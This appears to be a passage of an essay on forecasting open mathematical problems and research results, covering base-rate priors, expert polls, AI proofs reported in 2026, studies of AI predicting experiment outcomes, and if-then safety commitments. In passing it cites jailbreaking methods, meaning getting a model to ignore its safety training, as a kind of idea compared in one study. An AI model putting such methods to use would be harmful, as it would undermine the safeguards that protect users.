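Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* explains why Laplace's rule is a poor one for ambitious projects. The paper forecasts artificial general intelligence (AGI), software that can do virtually any mental task as well as a person can. Researchers began trying to build it in 1956, and after 64 years without success, the rule gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But the same rule would have given the field's founders a 50% chance of succeeding in their first year and a 91% chance in their first ten. The estimate also depends on an arbitrary choice of trial length, since counting months instead of years raises the 91% to 99%.

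Davidson addresses this by setting the chance of success in the first year from the record of similar projects, which suggests about 1/170 for notable mathematical conjectures. In the simplest version, if the first-year chance is 1/X, the next year's chance after n years of failure is 1/(X + n). Davidson calls this a semi-informative prior because it uses a little outside knowledge but nothing about how the work is going.

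Here are each rule's January 2026 forecasts for the Riemann hypothesis and Navier–Stokes. Navier–Stokes counts as 26 years old because the Clay Mathematics Institute named it a Millennium Prize Problem in 2000.

| Rule | Riemann solved in 2026 | Navier–Stokes solved in 2026 | Both, if unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 1% | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Age rule | 0.6% | 3.7% | 1 in 4,500 |
| Laplace | 0.6% | 3.6% | 1 in 4,700 |
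| Davidson's rule, starting at 1/170 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 1 in 66,000 |

A problem's age depends partly on which starting date one chooses. Mathematicians were already working on the same question about fluids in the 1930s, and dating it from 1934 lowers the age rule's 3.7% to 1.1%. Lipton and Regan likewise date P versus NP from either Cook's paper or a letter Kurt Gödel wrote in 1956.

### Two problems in one year

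The probability of one in 10,000 is correct only for someone who named those two problems beforehand. For that person, the result would be 13.3 bits of surprise, which is very strong evidence against the 1% rate.

Six of the Millennium problems were still open at the start of 2026. At 1% each, the chance that at least two of the six would fall within the year was about 1 in 700, or 9.4 bits. Over the 84 open conjectures in Hisano and Sornette's list, the chance of at least two solutions in a year is about one in five. An observer who waits to see which problems fall, and only then works out how unlikely it was, can make an ordinary year look miraculous. (2026 was still not an ordinary year. Todd notes that by October AI had solved hundreds of other open problems.)

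The multiplication also assumes that the two solutions have separate causes. Suppose a forecaster thought there was a 2% chance that AI would become good enough in 2026 to have a 50% chance of solving each problem, and that otherwise neither would be solved. Each problem would still have had a 1% chance of being solved, but the chance of both would have been 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 200. That is fifty times the 1 in 10,000 found by multiplying the two 1% chances. Anyone forecasting several results from the same source has to consider what could make them all arrive together, because the individual probabilities don't show this.

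A yearly rate also doesn't account for how much work is done each year. Davidson therefore tries counting trials in researcher-years and computing power instead of calendar years, which raises the estimates for AGI by a factor of two to four. The difference could be much larger for mathematics. If AI systems had put as much effort into the Riemann hypothesis during 2026 as people had since 1859, the age rule, applied to effort instead of time, would have given a 50% chance of a solution that year instead of 0.6%. This calculation helps explain why the yearly rates failed, but it would have been hard to use in advance, because nobody had a good measure of either kind of effort in January, and an hour of an AI system's work may be worth much more or less than an hour of a mathematician's.

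Developments in mathematics sometimes suggest that an open problem may soon be solved. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *My responses to GASARCH's P vs. NP poll*, describes how Fermat's Last Theorem seemed an isolated curiosity for centuries (Carl Friedrich Gauss thought so) until mathematicians connected it to the well-developed theory of elliptic curves in the 1980s. A proof followed about a decade later. At the time of the connection, the age rule would have given the theorem about a 0.3% chance of being proved each year, but someone who understood the connection could reasonably have given it a much higher chance.

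### The dates people gave

Todd quotes a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, all with papers at top conferences. Their median estimate for when AI would solve an unsolved mathematical problem like a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came less than two years after the survey.

If the researchers had in mind a constant yearly chance with a median of 2054, they gave a solution by September 2026 about a 4% chance. The crude model did better. With six problems that each have a 1% chance per year of being solved, it gives about a 10% chance of at least one solution over the same 21 months, and a median wait of about eleven and a half years for the first. The model also counts solutions by people, so the comparison isn't quite fair. But the researchers' answer makes sense only if they thought people would solve such problems first, or that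 these problems were much harder than the average famous conjecture.

Todd's own forecast was a 7% chance by December 2027, which gives a Brier score of 0.86 and 3.8 bits of surprise. Todd attributes the mistake to not expecting AI to master the FrontierMath benchmark so quickly, and to expecting a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having truly new insights. The second expectation was reasonable, and many people shared it. After Google DeepMind found new solutions to the fluid equations, Live Science wrote that AI was "still some distance" from solving the prize problem.

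Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, however, correctly predicted the progress in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy". Schmidt makes many forecasts, so a single correct prediction is weak evidence of skill, but it shows that someone could publicly hold the right view more than a year ahead.

The longest record of dated forecasts comes from three polls on P versus NP that the computer scientist William Gasarch conducted among his colleagues. The latest results are in Hemaspaandra's *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100* (2019). In the first poll, published in 2002, 17 of 100 respondents wrongly expected an answer by the end of 2019. The share expecting one before 2100 fell from 62% in 2002 to 53% in 2012, then rose to 66% in 2019, although Gasarch saw little or no progress on the problem between the last two polls.

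Lance Fortnow, who writes a blog on complexity theory with Gasarch, said in the 2019 poll that he would "always say 50 years in the future". He was half joking, but someone who believes in a constant rate should answer this way, because the expected wait never shortens. Among the respondents who had seriously studied the problem, 55% expected a solution before 2100. A constant rate of 1% a year from 2019 gives a 56% chance. The match is probably a coincidence, since a share of people isn't a probability, but it suggests that expert opinion added little information about the date beyond the base rate.

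Aaronson refused to give a date. He cited Deutsch's case against putting probabilities on new knowledge, and said he couldn't say whether the wait would be decades, centuries or millennia. The results of 2026 partly support him, because forecasts for other famous problems were wrong by decades. But those results don't support giving up on probabilities. Todd's 7% was a poor forecast, but a reader who took it seriously would have been less surprised than one who assumed the event was impossible.

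A few of the people Gasarch polled in 2019 correctly expected AI to speed up mathematics. Ryan Krusinga thought artificial mathematicians would bring a solution to P versus NP sooner than most people expected. Bogdan Grechuk predicted that within twenty years, or by about 2039, a mathematician's role would be to press a button and see whether a proof came out. That date looks too late, but it was closer than AI researchers' predictions five years later.

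Gasarch's forecasts for another problem, the Unique Games Conjecture, show that a forecast can be correct as worded even when the forecaster expected something else. The conjecture says, roughly, that for a certain type of puzzle no fast algorithm can tell the cases where almost every rule can be satisfied from those where almost none can. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, recalls thinking in 2006 that someone would prove it by 2011, in 2016 that it would happen by 2026, and in January 2026 that it would happen by 2046. OpenAI released a proof in autumn 2026. The last two forecasts were therefore correct, but Gasarch counts the final one as really wrong because he had expected a proof to take another 10 to 20 years.

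Asking for a probability for each period would have exposed the error. Suppose Gasarch had put 5% on the ten years from 2026 to 2035, spread evenly, and the rest on later years. He would have given 2026 a probability of 0.5%, for a surprise of 7.6 bits. The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* quotes an even safer forecast by the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who wrote that computers would revolutionise pure mathematics "during the next century". He was right, but the period was too long for anyone to plan around.

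### Opinion on which way

Direction forecasts held up better.

| Question | Opinion beforehand | Answer in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the Riemann hypothesis true? | Most mathematicians expected yes | Yes |
| Can Navier–Stokes solutions blow up? | Divided | Yes |
| Is the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture true? | No firm consensus | No |
| Does ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication, equal 2? | Many researchers expected yes | No |
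| Is the Exponential Time Hypothesis true? | 70% yes (Ryan Williams) | No |
| Is its strong form true? | 25% yes (Ryan Williams) | No |
| Is the Unique Games Conjecture true? | No consensus in 2012 | Yes |

Only ω and the Exponential Time Hypothesis clearly went against the listed opinion. Serious mathematicians had been looking for a counterexample to the smooth Poincaré conjecture for years, and in 2009 Michael Freedman and three colleagues used computers to test candidates. Barak described opinion on the Unique Games Conjecture as unsettled in 2012, and opinion shifted before the proof came. After a partial result in 2018, a commenter on Fortnow's blog reported moving from "agnostic" to "almost certainly true".

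Forecasting which way a problem will be resolved leaves less room for error than forecasting when. A forecaster who knows nothing can give each direction 50% and get one bit of surprise whatever happens, whereas spreading the probability evenly over the years of a century gives 6.6 bits.

The seven questions are also a small and famous sample. Experts disagree about how good mathematicians are in general at guessing which way open problems will be resolved. *Guessing the Truth* (2010), a post on Lipton's blog, reports that colleagues often claimed to be pretty good at it, but disputes the claim. A new counterexample to the Hirsch conjecture prompted the post. The conjecture was that, on a many-sided shape in d dimensions with n flat faces, any corner can be reached from any other along at most n − d edges.

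Fortnow (2018), in *NP is Hard*, answers that such lists pick out the surprises and ignore the vast majority of theorems that went the way people expected. He compares relying on them to expecting to win the lottery because other people have won. He is right that a base rate needs both the surprises and the expected results, but nobody seems to have counted them. Lipton and Regan said in 2019 that there was little data on the odds people gave for problems other than P versus NP.

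Mathematicians can also correctly change their minds about a conjecture before anyone proves or disproves it. *Watching Over the Zeroes* (2018) describes a conjecture from 1885 that would have implied the Riemann hypothesis. It says that, among the whole numbers up to n with no repeated prime factor, the count with an even number of prime factors and the count with an odd number never differ by more than √n. People widely believed it at first, but opinion began to turn in the 1940s. By the late 1970s, specialists were convinced that it was false and that better algorithms would show this. Andrew Odlyzko and Herman te Riele disproved it in 1985.

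By then computers had checked the conjecture for every n into the billions without finding an exception. The specialists gave more weight to theoretical reasons for doubt than to this evidence, and they were right. Gowers (2023) argues in *What Makes Mathematicians Believe Unproved Mathematical Statements?* that when mathematicians call a statement likely, they are judging whether there is probably a reason for it to be true, and that a surprising pattern with no reason behind it would be a kind of miracle. Someone forecasting which way a single problem will be resolved can therefore look for such a reason, whereas logical induction guarantees nothing about the price on any particular day.

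The share of respondents to Gasarch's polls who thought P and NP were different rose from 61% in 2002 to 83% in 2012 and 88% in 2019. Among those who had studied the problem seriously, it was 99%. Such polls measure how many people lean each way, not how strongly. If 100 people all think a statement is 60% likely, the poll result would be 100%.

Poll results also depend on who answers. The 2019 poll asked whether P equals BPP, which would mean, roughly, that randomness never gives an algorithm an important advantage. Among specialists, 98% said yes, compared with 60% of everyone else. A planner who read only the overall figure of 65% would have thought the field was deeply divided.

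Governments and companies bet on how an open problem will be resolved whenever they rely on encryption that nobody has proved secure. Some common methods are safe only if computers can't factor large numbers quickly. In a 2019 survey, 65% of respondents thought that no polynomial-time algorithm could do this, but neither specialists nor others were confident. Most systems on the internet therefore relied on an unproved belief. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography in use.

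### Scoring one expert's probabilities

Ryan Williams is unusual in having published probabilities for open problems. His "Some Estimated Likelihoods for Computational Complexity" (2019) gives one for each of about a dozen open statements, and Seto reproduces the table in *Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*. A single algorithm settled three of the statements in October 2026.

All three concern satisfiability, or SAT. A formula has n variables, each true or false, and a list of conditions, and the problem is to determine whether some setting of the variables meets every condition. In 3-SAT, each condition involves at most three variables. Trying every setting takes about 2^n steps. Researchers had reduced this to 1.588^n for 3-SAT in 1997 and to 1.307^n in 2011, using algorithms that make random choices.

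Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis in 1999. Under this hypothesis, the base can't keep falling towards 1, so every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero. Under the strong form, the best possible base approaches 2 as each condition involves more variables, so no algorithm does much better than trying every setting. A nondeterministic version of the strong form is stronger still. Under it, roughly, even checking a ready-made proof that no setting works can take almost as long as trying every setting. Each version implies the weaker ones, so refuting the ordinary hypothesis would refute all three.

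According to Fortnow and Gasarch (2026), in *The Exponential Time Refutation*, OpenAI's algorithm solves SAT with n variables and conditions of any fixed length in roughly 2^(n log log n/√log n) steps. The fraction multiplying n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the algorithm eventually takes fewer steps than c^n for every c above 1. But the fraction shrinks very slowly. If the constants that the formula leaves out are all 1, the algorithm needs fewer than 1.307^n steps only once n reaches about 2^560, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Extending the sequence of bases 1.588, 1.307 would never have predicted this result, which makes no noticeable difference on a real computer.

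Williams gave the ordinary hypothesis 70%, the strong form 25% and the nondeterministic version 15%. All three turned out to be false, so his Brier scores are 0.49, 0.06 and 0.02, an average of 0.19. That is better than the 0.25 he would have scored by answering 50% each time, but the average counts one event three times. His numbers divide into four possibilities: 15% that all three are true, 10% that only the nondeterministic version is false, 45% that only the ordinary hypothesis is true, and 30% that all three are false. He gave 30% to what happened, which is 1.7 bits of surprise and a mild error. One case is almost no evidence about his calibration.

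Williams was clearly right to doubt the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis. In slides titled *On the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis*, he says that it is false and that this is the minority opinion. Paul Beame told Gasarch in 2019 that it could plausibly be false even if P and NP are different, and suggested adding it to the next poll. Seto, who had a research grant for trying to refute it, also correctly believed that it was false but admitted to having no real grounds for this, so a forecaster can't learn much from Seto's belief.

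Wrongly predicting which way a problem will be resolved does more damage when more work depends on the prediction. Researchers had used the ordinary and strong forms to show that many other problems have no faster algorithms, and none of those arguments now establish their conclusions. Fortnow and Gasarch point out that the conclusions could still be true. The new algorithm also doesn't help with some related problems, including the travelling salesman problem, where translating the problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables.

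### When the date is a clue to the direction

In his 2019 poll, Gasarch asked people who believed that P and NP are different which answer they would expect if three eminent theorists told them that somebody had solved the problem, without saying which way. Of the 89 people who answered, 17 switched to P = NP. Gasarch was surprised that so few did, and said he would have switched himself.

His reasoning is sound. If P equals NP, somebody could show it tomorrow by finding a single algorithm. If they differ, a proof has to rule out every possible algorithm, and most researchers think they are far from such a proof. Suppose you are 90% sure that P and NP differ. You think that if they do, a proof has a 0.1% chance of appearing in a given year, and that if they are equal, an algorithm has a 1% chance. The probability that a proof appears that year is then 0.9 × 0.001 = 0.0009, and the probability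 that an algorithm does is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. If you hear that the problem has been solved, but not which way, you should put about 53% on P = NP.

Several respondents had a good reason for not switching, because who solved a problem, and by what kind of work, is evidence about the answer. The three theorists in Gasarch's story believed that P and NP differ and worked on proving results of that kind. Fortnow said he would have answered differently if experts on algorithms had been at the door.

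The Exponential Time Hypothesis was the same kind of question. One algorithm could refute it, while a proof would also have shown that P and NP differ. Williams gave the hypothesis a 70% chance of being true. Suppose that a refutation, if it was false, was ten times as likely to appear in a given year as a proof, if it was true. Then once someone announced that the question was settled, without saying which way, the probability that the hypothesis was false should have been 81%. If the chance of settling it in 2026 was 1%, the date accounts for 6.6 bits of surprise and the direction for only 0.3. The direction was a larger surprise to anyone who had been sure the hypothesis was true.

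Long-standing expert agreement on an answer is less reassuring to a planner than it looks when the opposite answer would be much easier to prove. The expected answer stays unproved for decades, and any result that does come is more likely to refute it than to prove it.

### Right answers by unexpected methods

People who correctly predict when a problem will be solved and which way can still be surprised by the proof. Fortnow wrote in 2018 that complexity theory had seen no very surprising theorems since the early 1990s but several surprising proofs. One of his examples was a guaranteed fast test for whether a number is prime. Researchers had expected such a test to exist but were surprised by how it was found.

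*Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026) gives a clear case from OpenAI's October release, the chromatic number of the plane. This is the smallest number of colours needed to colour every point of an infinite flat plane so that no two points exactly one inch apart have the same colour. For nearly seventy years mathematicians knew only that it was between 4 and 7. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey raised the lower limit to 5 by finding a set of 1,581 points that can't be coloured this way with four colours. Others later reduced the set to 509 points.

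OpenAI raised the lower bound to 6. When Gasarch first heard, he wrongly assumed that the AI had searched cleverly for a larger set of points. The proof uses colourings in which, roughly, each colour covers a region with a well-defined area. Mathematicians had studied such colourings before, but only to prove results about colourings of that kind. OpenAI showed that if the plane has any five-colouring, it also has one that meets a slightly looser version of this condition, and then showed that no five-colouring meets the looser condition.

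Gasarch's other surprises in the same release were about timing. One was a much higher lower bound for van der Waerden numbers, which measure how long a coloured row of numbers can avoid an evenly spaced run in one colour. He says the bound itself didn't surprise him, but the fact that it had been proved did. Another was a proof of Paul Erdős and Pál Turán's conjecture that if the reciprocals of a set of whole numbers add up to infinity, the set contains evenly spaced runs of every length. Mathematicians had proved this for runs of three in 2020. Gasarch thought people might prove it for runs of four but that anything longer was too hard, and the AI proved it for every length.

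Most people who try to forecast methods know they are guessing. Gasarch also asked what kind of mathematics would settle P versus NP, and 93 people answered in 2019. Sixteen said "new math", eight had no idea, and two said that if they knew, they would use it. Oliver Friedman's answer may be the most accurate so far, although it describes no mathematics. He expected a neural network to find a proof that people could check step by step without any sense of why it was true. Gasarch wrote that most, perhaps all, of OpenAI's October papers were hard to read even for experts.

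Someone who wants advance warning most needs to foresee the method. A person who expected larger sets of points to raise the plane's lower limit would have watched the computer searches, seen little improvement, and concluded that 6 was still far off.

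## Predicting experimental results and the next research idea

Experimental researchers often have a list of methods to try without knowing which will work, and each test costs money. They would save much of that money if they could predict the results, and since 2025 several groups have measured how well AI systems can do this. Predicting the next idea is harder, because it may not be on anyone's list.

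### Choosing between two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues tested whether an AI system could tell which of two research ideas had worked better. For example, a pair might be two methods of jailbreaking a model, or getting it to ignore its safety training. They took ideas and results from conference papers, gave the system descriptions of the ideas without the results, and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the right answer. Their system was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, trained further on 6,000 older pairs and given a tool for finding related papers. It chose correctly on 77% of 1,585 newer pairs.

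Without the further training, GPT-4.1 scored about 52% even with the search tool. Wen and colleagues describe this as no better than guessing, which may be too harsh. They asked about each pair twice, with the order swapped, and marked the answer wrong if it changed. Guessing at random each time would score only 25%, so GPT-4.1 may have had some ability to predict the results but been too easily influenced by the order.

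The researchers also recruited 25 experts in language processing to judge 45 of the pairs, with five experts voting on each. The experts' majority vote was right on 22 pairs (48.9%), and the system was right on 29 (64.4%). Someone tossing a coin would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time, so the system probably had some skill on these pairs. But a gap of seven pairs is too small to show how far ahead of the experts it was. The experts spent about nine minutes on each judgement, and a researcher deciding whether to spend months on a project would think longer.

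The main risk in a test like this is leakage, where the system already has access to the answers. At least one idea in every test pair came out after GPT-4.1's training data ended in June 2024, and the search tool returned only papers from before then. The system could also have used shortcuts, such as always picking the newer idea, which might score well because published papers usually report that the new method won. But it was about equally accurate whether the newer or the older idea had won, and adding the names of famous laboratories to the losing ideas made little difference. Wen and colleagues also tested 289 possible shortcuts that a language model suggested, such as favouring more specialised ideas. Accuracy averaged 81% on pairs where the shortcut pointed to the right answer and 69% where it pointed to the wrong one, so the system seems to have used such features a little without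 depending on them.

A final test used 33 pairs from unpublished projects, so the answers couldn't have leaked. Each pair compared a new idea with an existing method, and the system got 21 right, or 63.6%. Random guessing would do at least that well about 8% of the time, and it may be too weak a baseline. If new ideas usually lost, always picking the existing method would also have scored well.

The system can't explain its choices. When Wen and colleagues trained it to write out its reasoning before answering, accuracy fell to 48%. A funder could still use it to decide which projects to try first, but would have trouble telling when a new project was too different from earlier ones for the system to be reliable.

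### Learning from earlier experiments

In *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to predict how much each change would improve results, rather than just which change would work best. They ran 2,653 experiments in nine settings, including training small language models from scratch and making a finished model run faster. Each experiment measured the effect of a change, such as a different mix of training data. The experiments took about 172,000 hours on H100s, a type of AI chip. Claude then predicted the effects from descriptions of the changes, with or without records of other experiments.

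They scored the predictions by rank correlation, which is 1 if the predicted order matches the real order exactly and 0 if the two are unrelated. The table also shows each correlation as the share of pairs the model would order correctly, assuming predictions and results roughly follow bell curves.

| Records given to the model | Rank correlation without records | With records | Pairs in the right order |
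|---|---|---|---|
| From the same setting | 0.51 | 0.77 | 68%, rising to 79% |
| From other settings | 0.63 | 0.73 | 72%, rising to 77% |

(The rows cover different sets of experiments, so the starting points differ.)

Records improved predictions more than extra reasoning did. In one setting, giving Opus 5 much more time to reason raised its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65, while records raised it to 0.89 even with little time to reason. The worst of 13 models with records also did slightly better than the best model without them. The predictions therefore seem to depend heavily on the results of similar experiments, and they could be much worse for a change unlike anything tried before.

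Similarity to past experiments isn't enough to predict results, though. Wang and colleagues compared the model with a simple method that looks up the most similar ones. For Nanochat, a model-training project, the simple method predicted that a variant of a training algorithm called Muon would help, because Muon had helped elsewhere. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the variant made its results worse. Opus 5 predicted the size of the drop almost exactly, even without records.

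Better predictions also led to better searches. In each of eight rounds, the model chose three of 16 new candidate experiments to run. After 24 experiments, the best improvement it had found was on average 15.8% larger if it had started with records from the same setting, and 11.6% larger with records from other settings. The researchers supplied every candidate, so the model never had to generate an experiment itself.

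*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) is a test in which an AI system or a human expert designs a series of experiments to improve a model, and a separate AI system writes the code. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the score of each of 1,173 of these experiments from its description and the earlier scores in the series. They divided each error by the typical change from one score to the next, and compared the models' predictions with very simple guesses. Repeating the last score gave an average error of 0.61, and repeating the best score so far gave 0.56. Even a perfect forecaster couldn't get below about 0.21, because the same experiment gives slightly different scores each time.

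The best models had closed about half of the gap between 0.61 and the estimated limit of 0.21, which puts their error at about 0.41. The true limit is probably higher because the estimate leaves out differences in how the coding system carries out the same instructions, so the models may be closer to the limit than they look.

Their predictions are improving slowly, with the error falling by about 0.05 a year. Yet since December 2025, the amount of computing the best models need to reach good results has halved about every three months. The best of them, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, needed less than half as much computing as the best human experts. The two measures have different scales, but it looks as if AI systems can become much better at research without becoming much better at predicting its results.

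### A map of research concepts

A new idea often combines concepts that researchers have studied only separately. In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (2022), Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues tried to forecast such combinations with link prediction, a method for guessing which new connections will form in a network. They extracted 64,719 concepts from 143,000 AI papers published between 1992 and 2020, and linked two concepts if they appeared together in a title or abstract. They gave ten methods the network as it stood in an earlier year, such as 2018, and had them rank 10 million unlinked pairs by how likely they were to be linked by 2021.

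Very simple rules did surprisingly well. One adds up how many links the two concepts already have, on the theory that popular concepts keep gaining new links. Another counts the concepts linked to both. If "robot arm" and "language model" are both linked to hundreds of the same concepts but have never appeared together, somebody will probably combine them soon. The most accurate methods fed measures like these into a machine learning model.

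The best methods reached an AUC of 93%. Given one pair that later became linked and one that didn't, they rank the linked pair higher 93% of the time. For pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers, the AUC was above 99%. Krenn and colleagues call this pattern almost deterministic and don't have an explanation for it.

These figures make the forecasts sound more useful than they are, because only about 1–3% of the unlinked pairs became linked. A method with an AUC of 93% might flag 79% of the pairs that will link and 10% of those that won't. If 2% of all pairs link, only about 14% of the flagged pairs will be correct. That is seven times the rate from picking at random, but the method would still flag over a million pairs in a list of 10 million.

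A link also contains very little information about the research. "Language model" and "chess" would get the same link whether a paper reported that language models play chess well or badly. The network doesn't show whether a combination will matter, and Krenn and colleagues point out that the most predictable combinations may be the least surprising.

The network also can't produce a new concept. The researchers compiled their list of concepts from papers up to 2020, so it included some that had no links when the forecasts began and that a real forecaster in 2018 might not have had. This is like giving the Stone Age man in MacIntyre's story a list that already includes "wheel" and asking him what people would attach it to.

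### The papers that are hardest to predict

*Surprising combinations of research contents and contexts are related to impact* (Shi and Evans, 2023) used a similar method to look for papers that were hard to predict. Its model learned from past papers which topics papers tend to combine and which journals they tend to cite together. It covered almost 20 million biomedical papers, about 540,000 physics papers and 6.5 million patents. Given a real combination of topics from the following year and a random one, the model identified the real one at least 95% of the time, so most research stays close to what came before.

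The exceptions were unusually influential. Nearly half of the biomedical papers with the most surprising combinations of both topics and journals were among the 10% most cited of their year, about five times the rate for an average paper. They came most often from researchers in one field who had solved a problem for readers in a distant one. This makes them hard to predict, because people who follow a field mostly follow the researchers in it.

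Citations are an imperfect measure of importance, and other work has found a more complicated pattern. *Technological impact of biomedical research* (2020) describes an earlier study in which the papers with the most impact combined mostly conventional pairings with some very unusual ones. It also cites evidence that patents with new combinations have more variable outcomes, including more failures. Shi and Evans could count only published work, and many unusual combinations presumably failed before publication. But their result is still a problem for using link prediction as an early warning, because link prediction gives its lowest probabilities to many of the papers that turn out to matter most.

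### Discoveries made more than once

When several people independently make the same discovery at about the same time, the state of the field may have made it foreseeable. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases. The writer Brian Potter, quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, describes some famous ones. Alexander Graham Bell filed his telephone patent hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office, and Jack Kilby and Robert Noyce both patented integrated circuits in 1959. In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis.

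The sociologist Robert Merton went further in 1961. *Classics in Historiography of Science* quotes his hypothesis that "all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples", so the discoveries that need explaining are those made only once. One of his examples was Henry Cavendish, who left many findings unpublished when he died in 1810. Other scientists later made the same discoveries without knowing of his work. Cavendish's notes are better evidence than a list of discoveries made more than once, because a historian can check what happened to each finding in them, including any that nobody rediscovered.

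A long list of simultaneous discoveries doesn't show that discoveries are inevitable. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price compared scientists to 1,000 blindfolded people who each reach for one of 1,000 apples on a tree. On average, 37% of the apples are reached by one person, 26% by two or more, and 37% by nobody, so 42% of the apples that anyone reaches are reached by more than one person. In the same way, many discoveries could be made by several people independently while others that were just as feasible go unmade for years.

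People who make the same discovery also tend to resemble one another. *Progression of the Inevitable* recounts that Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace both arrived at natural selection after reading the same book by Malthus. Both were also British naturalists who had collected specimens in the tropics. Their agreement shows that people with that background could have the idea, but it is much weaker evidence that a chemist or a government official could have predicted it. The two AI companies are an even clearer case. They train similar systems with similar methods on much of the same text, so when both systems find the same algorithm, that is closer to one observation than to two.

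Even taken at face value, simultaneous discovery shows only that people close to a problem could make the discovery, not that anyone could have predicted it. Neither Bell nor Gray predicted the other's telephone before having the idea for one himself. Ogburn and Thomas seem to have accepted this. According to AcaWiki's summary of *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, they thought inventions were inevitable once the preconditions were in place, but unknowable in advance.

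Multiples do support one useful forecast, that a second discoverer may be close behind the first. A company can make this forecast only about an idea it already has. If it finds a dangerous technique and keeps it secret, it should expect that a competitor with similar tools could find it soon.

### Choosing an idea and thinking of one

In *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested how well models could choose and propose approaches for the same discoveries. They built questions from 4,760 scientific advances published between January 2024 and March 2026, and tested models on advances that came after their training data ended. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose the approach that led to an advance from four options 79% of the time, against 25% for guessing. When it had to propose an approach itself, its answers scored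 only 3.3 out of 10 for similarity to what the researchers had done.

One question was about strengthening the pain relief from opioids without worsening their effects on breathing and the heart. Researchers succeeded with compounds that make the opioid receptor release a molecule called GTP more readily than bind it. The multiple-choice version listed this approach among its four options, so a student who had never thought of GTP release could have picked it, with a one-in-four chance by guessing. GPT-5.4 picked a different option. When asked to propose its own method, it suggested linking a statistical model of the receptor to drug-design software, and the proposal didn't include the finding about GTP release.

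An AI system with access to the published result wrote the four options. Choosing among them takes at most two bits of information, and the options supply the rest. However, the low score for proposals may exaggerate the models' weakness, because a problem can have several solutions and a proposal that differs from the published one might still work. Models scored between 4.8 and 6.0 for feasibility, well above their scores for similarity.

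GPT-5.4 did no better than chance at predicting whether an advance would happen by a given date. This result is harder to interpret because many of the questions described a real finding with one detail changed. The model also scored about 50% on advances from before its training data ended, so the difficulty may have little to do with predicting the future.

Models can come much closer to predicting a new idea when given the papers it builds on. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave models the key references of a real AI paper and asked them to write its title and abstract. In one case, the references included work on how language models internally represent truth and on whether they can recognize questions that have no answer. The real paper found a direction in a model's internal activity that marks unanswerable questions. A system based on GPT-5, with access only to earlier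 papers, proposed almost the same idea and scored 9 out of 10 for similarity.

That was an unusually good result. The system's average was 5.9, while submitting one of the references as its answer would have scored 4.3. The references are also a very large hint. When models had to guess a paper's key references from its authors' names, with as many guesses as there were references, they found only about 7% of them. A forecaster who isn't given the references must first predict which earlier work the next idea will combine.

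An AI system can partly make up for this by producing many ideas. *Sci-Reasoning* (Liu, Harmon and Zhang, 2026) found that models given a successful paper's predecessors matched its direction up to 49% of the time in ten tries, as judged by a language model. In *HindSight* (Jiang, 2026), an AI system read AI papers from before June 2023 and wrote 100 ideas, 81 of which resembled at least one later paper. But its training data ran until December 2023, so it may have seen some of those papers, and resembling one paper out of nearly 28,000 isn't difficult. The ideas that an AI judge rated as more novel tended to match less well, so the system, like link prediction, was best at foreseeing ordinary work.

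Jaffe and Sherburn looked for new ideas directly by having an AI model classify 540 of the solutions that models submitted in TasteVal. It found no component that wasn't already in the literature, either in those solutions or in about 1,600 further experiments from the best runs. The human experts' solutions contained no inventions either, and the tasks may not have needed any, so this result doesn't show that AI systems can't invent.

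These results support only part of Popper's argument that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge. In experimental research, someone can describe an idea completely and still not know whether it works. The answer is new knowledge, and Wen and colleagues' system predicted it much better than chance. That counts against Deutsch's view that nobody can give a reasonable probability for an outcome that depends on new knowledge, though he could fairly reply that the system had no explanation for its choices.

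Popper's argument still holds for ideas that nobody has written down. A system that generates and ranks thousands of ideas doesn't get around it, because once the right idea is on the list, somebody has already had it. Such a list could still give a safety team some warning, since describing a dangerous method may take minutes and making it work may take months. But the team would get warning only of methods on the list, and would have to look well below the top of the ranking to find the surprising ones.

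## Safety commitments tied to named capabilities

Once a safety team can describe a danger, it can write a rule in advance for how to respond. The rule is usually an if-then commitment, which ties a protection or a pause to a named capability. Karnofsky, who commissioned the study of science fiction writers' predictions, worked on the idea with METR in 2023 and explained it in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a US think tank.

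In September 2023, Anthropic published the first policy that tied safety commitments to named capabilities. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, 11 other companies have since adopted similar policies, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union have built on them. Because these policies are about models that don't exist yet, writing one requires several forecasts, only some of which concern when a capability will arrive.

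### From a harm to a rule

Karnofsky's main example starts from the harm of far more people being able to make chemical or biological weapons. Few people have the expertise, and very few of them want to use it. An AI model that advised as well as a human expert could supply the expertise to everyone else. Naming the harm takes a partial content forecast, because somebody has to foresee how a future model could lead to it. This forecast was fairly easy because human advisers already exist, so the forecaster only had to imagine a model taking their place.

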